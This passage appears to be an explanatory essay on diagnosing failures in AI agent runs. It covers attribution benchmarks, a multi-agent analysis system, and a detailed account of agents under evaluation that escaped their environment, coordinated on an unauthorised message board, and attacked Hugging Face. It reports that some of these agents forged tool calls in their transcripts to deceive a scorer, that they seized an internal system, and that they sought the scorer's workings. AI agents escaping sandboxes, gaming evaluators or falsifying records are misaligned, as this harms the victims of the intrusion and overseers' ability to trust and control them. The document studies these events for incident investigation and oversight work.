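A reader who knows that a run failed has the narrower task of finding the step that caused the failure. In Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, a model reads the log of a failed run and has to identify which agent was responsible and at which step. TRAIL, from the same year, uses trajectories in which people have marked the errors. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models score only 11% on TRAIL. Newer models may do considerably better. Claude matched the human labels more often in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, though that comparison also accepted answers one step off.

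These comparisons treat the human labels as correct, so they can't show how often people find the right step. People may also disagree for good reasons. In the data job, one reader might blame the command that ran on the wrong machine, another might blame the step where the agent accepted H3 without opening a file, and a third might blame the rollback itself. Correcting any of these could have prevented the wrong repair. A benchmark that accepts only one step would mark two of the three readers wrong.

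Rerunning the task can settle part of such a disagreement. Manglik and colleagues mention DoVer, a system that replays a run with a targeted change to see whether the change removes the failure. This is similar to rerunning the rollback decision with a different disk reading.

A decision log should make errors easier to find, because readers can follow each entry to the evidence it cites. But if an entry omits what really influenced a choice, readers would look in the wrong place, so the benefit needs to be measured. Researchers could test this directly by giving people the same failed runs with and without decision logs, then comparing how often and how quickly they find the error.

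### Reading many trajectories at once

Some faults are hard to recognise in a single run. Manglik and colleagues built a system that looks for patterns across a collection of trajectories. Some of its agents read a sample and propose hypotheses about the behaviour in it. Other agents each test one hypothesis on every trajectory and mark it as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. The system reports only the confirmed findings, along with how common each pattern is and which trajectories contain it.

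In one example, agents answered difficult exam questions with the help of Python code. In 94 of the 112 wrong answers that involved code, the program ran without an error message but used the wrong mathematical model. This is partly to be expected, since a wrong answer from code that runs cleanly will often have such a cause. The 19 runs in which the agent cross-checked its result are more informative. The agent never caught the mistake, because it checked only that the calculation was consistent with the same wrong model. Someone who read one of these runs on its own might have found the cross-check reassuring.

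The study also tested whether people could use the reports. Experts received a report about an agent's trajectories and changed the agent's harness in response. Performance rose 30.4 percentage points over the unmodified harness with this system's reports, and 16.2 points with the best rival system's reports (p = 0.016). The difference between these gains is more informative than either gain alone, since experts might have improved the harness without a report. It is the best evidence here that the form of a record affects what people achieve with it. It doesn't show that the experts identified the true causes, because a change can work for another reason. The researchers were also testing their own system.

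Links in such reports are more likely to work if they use short identifiers. Language models often miscopy long random ones, and Manglik and colleagues saw fewer invented references when they gave trajectories short names. Labels such as "E-31" in the rollback entry have the same advantage, and people can remember them.

### The records of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and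 files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The investigators had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. To find out how much was missing from the transcripts, they picked 100 board messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts had small gaps, partly because resetting an agent's environment could erase its recent history. The agents had also communicated elsewhere, but apparently much less.

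Some of the surviving records were false. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had replaced tool calls so that the transcript listed a command that never ran. The cases METR found were all small, obvious tests of this technique, but it can't rule out subtler ones. Whenever agents explained why they did this, the reason they gave was to deceive an automated scorer, not people.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so nobody could have read all of this material in the time available. But the messages were easy to search because the agents began each one with the same two letters, which let the investigators pick out 1.2 million relevant entries from about 20 million in the same store. Many messages also named their sender and recipient, so the investigators could trace them to the agents that wrote and read them, then examine the reasoning on both sides.

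The investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 worth of computing and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One of these agents left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. When an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR can't rule out that it misled the investigators.

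The investigators checked samples by hand, but messages and snippets of reasoning were hard to understand without much context. They first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. METR is less confident in its account than it would be for an incident that people could read through themselves, though it says the investigation would have been impossible in that time without AI.

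### What the reasoning showed about motive

METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test's scorer worked. Earlier public accounts had said they were looking for the test's answers. Each agent had to obtain a secret string by exploiting a particular weakness in a program, but an estimated 30% to 40% of the benchmark's programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to get the strings by other means. They didn't use them because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face.

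As far as METR could establish, the belief was false. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have submitted the strings for full marks. They had inferred the check from a paper about the benchmark, and hundreds of agents worked for days on plans based on that inference. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 attack actions from the company's logs, but a list of actions can't show the mistaken belief behind them, so METR needed the agents' messages and reasoning to find it.

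Stated reasons can be unfaithful, but the agents' behaviour supports these. Before the attack, most of the activity on the board was about how to deceive the scorer, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for others. An agent that only wanted the answer to its own task would have had no reason to do that. The agents also showed little interest in altering their chains of thought, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read them.

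OpenAI's technical report gives a slightly different motive, saying the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. Each account could be true of different agents, and METR says only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by interest in the scorer.

Outsiders can't easily decide between them. METR's private report contained more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only 30. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI's own report for quoting essentially none. Readers therefore have the conclusion about motive but few of the links between it and the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had warned that public incident reports leave out sensitive material such as chains of thought. It recommends examining activity logs,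 system documentation and access, and details of the agent's tools.

### Evidence that people saw and did not act on

OpenAI's staff saw some of the evidence weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, OpenAI says, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an evaluation whose agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal system. It made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the leaders of incident response did not yet understand why the messages mattered. OpenAI detected the later activity on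 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

The responders in June had found the message board, so searching wasn't the only difficulty. Their case resembles those in which Wang and colleagues saw agents acknowledge contrary evidence and carry on. A decision log might have helped. If the entry for letting the run continue had named a condition for reopening the decision, such as agents sharing credentials, the next alert could have brought the decision back to someone's attention. OpenAI has since said it is putting much more computing power into monitoring chains of thought, which should produce more alerts, but someone still has to connect those alerts and act on them.

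### What stayed unknown

METR could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. It also could not be certain that the message board was intact, because agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it by 19 July and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. It thinks the agents are unlikely to have changed anything important, because they had little reason to and METR saw them fail to delete messages.

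The agreed scope did not cover other questions, including how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would want a full investigation to look for the training runs that reinforced such behaviour, and that this could take weeks or months.

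The investigators also had no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. They could read what an agent wrote before joining the attack, but they could not remove its belief about the scorer from the context and test whether it would still have joined.
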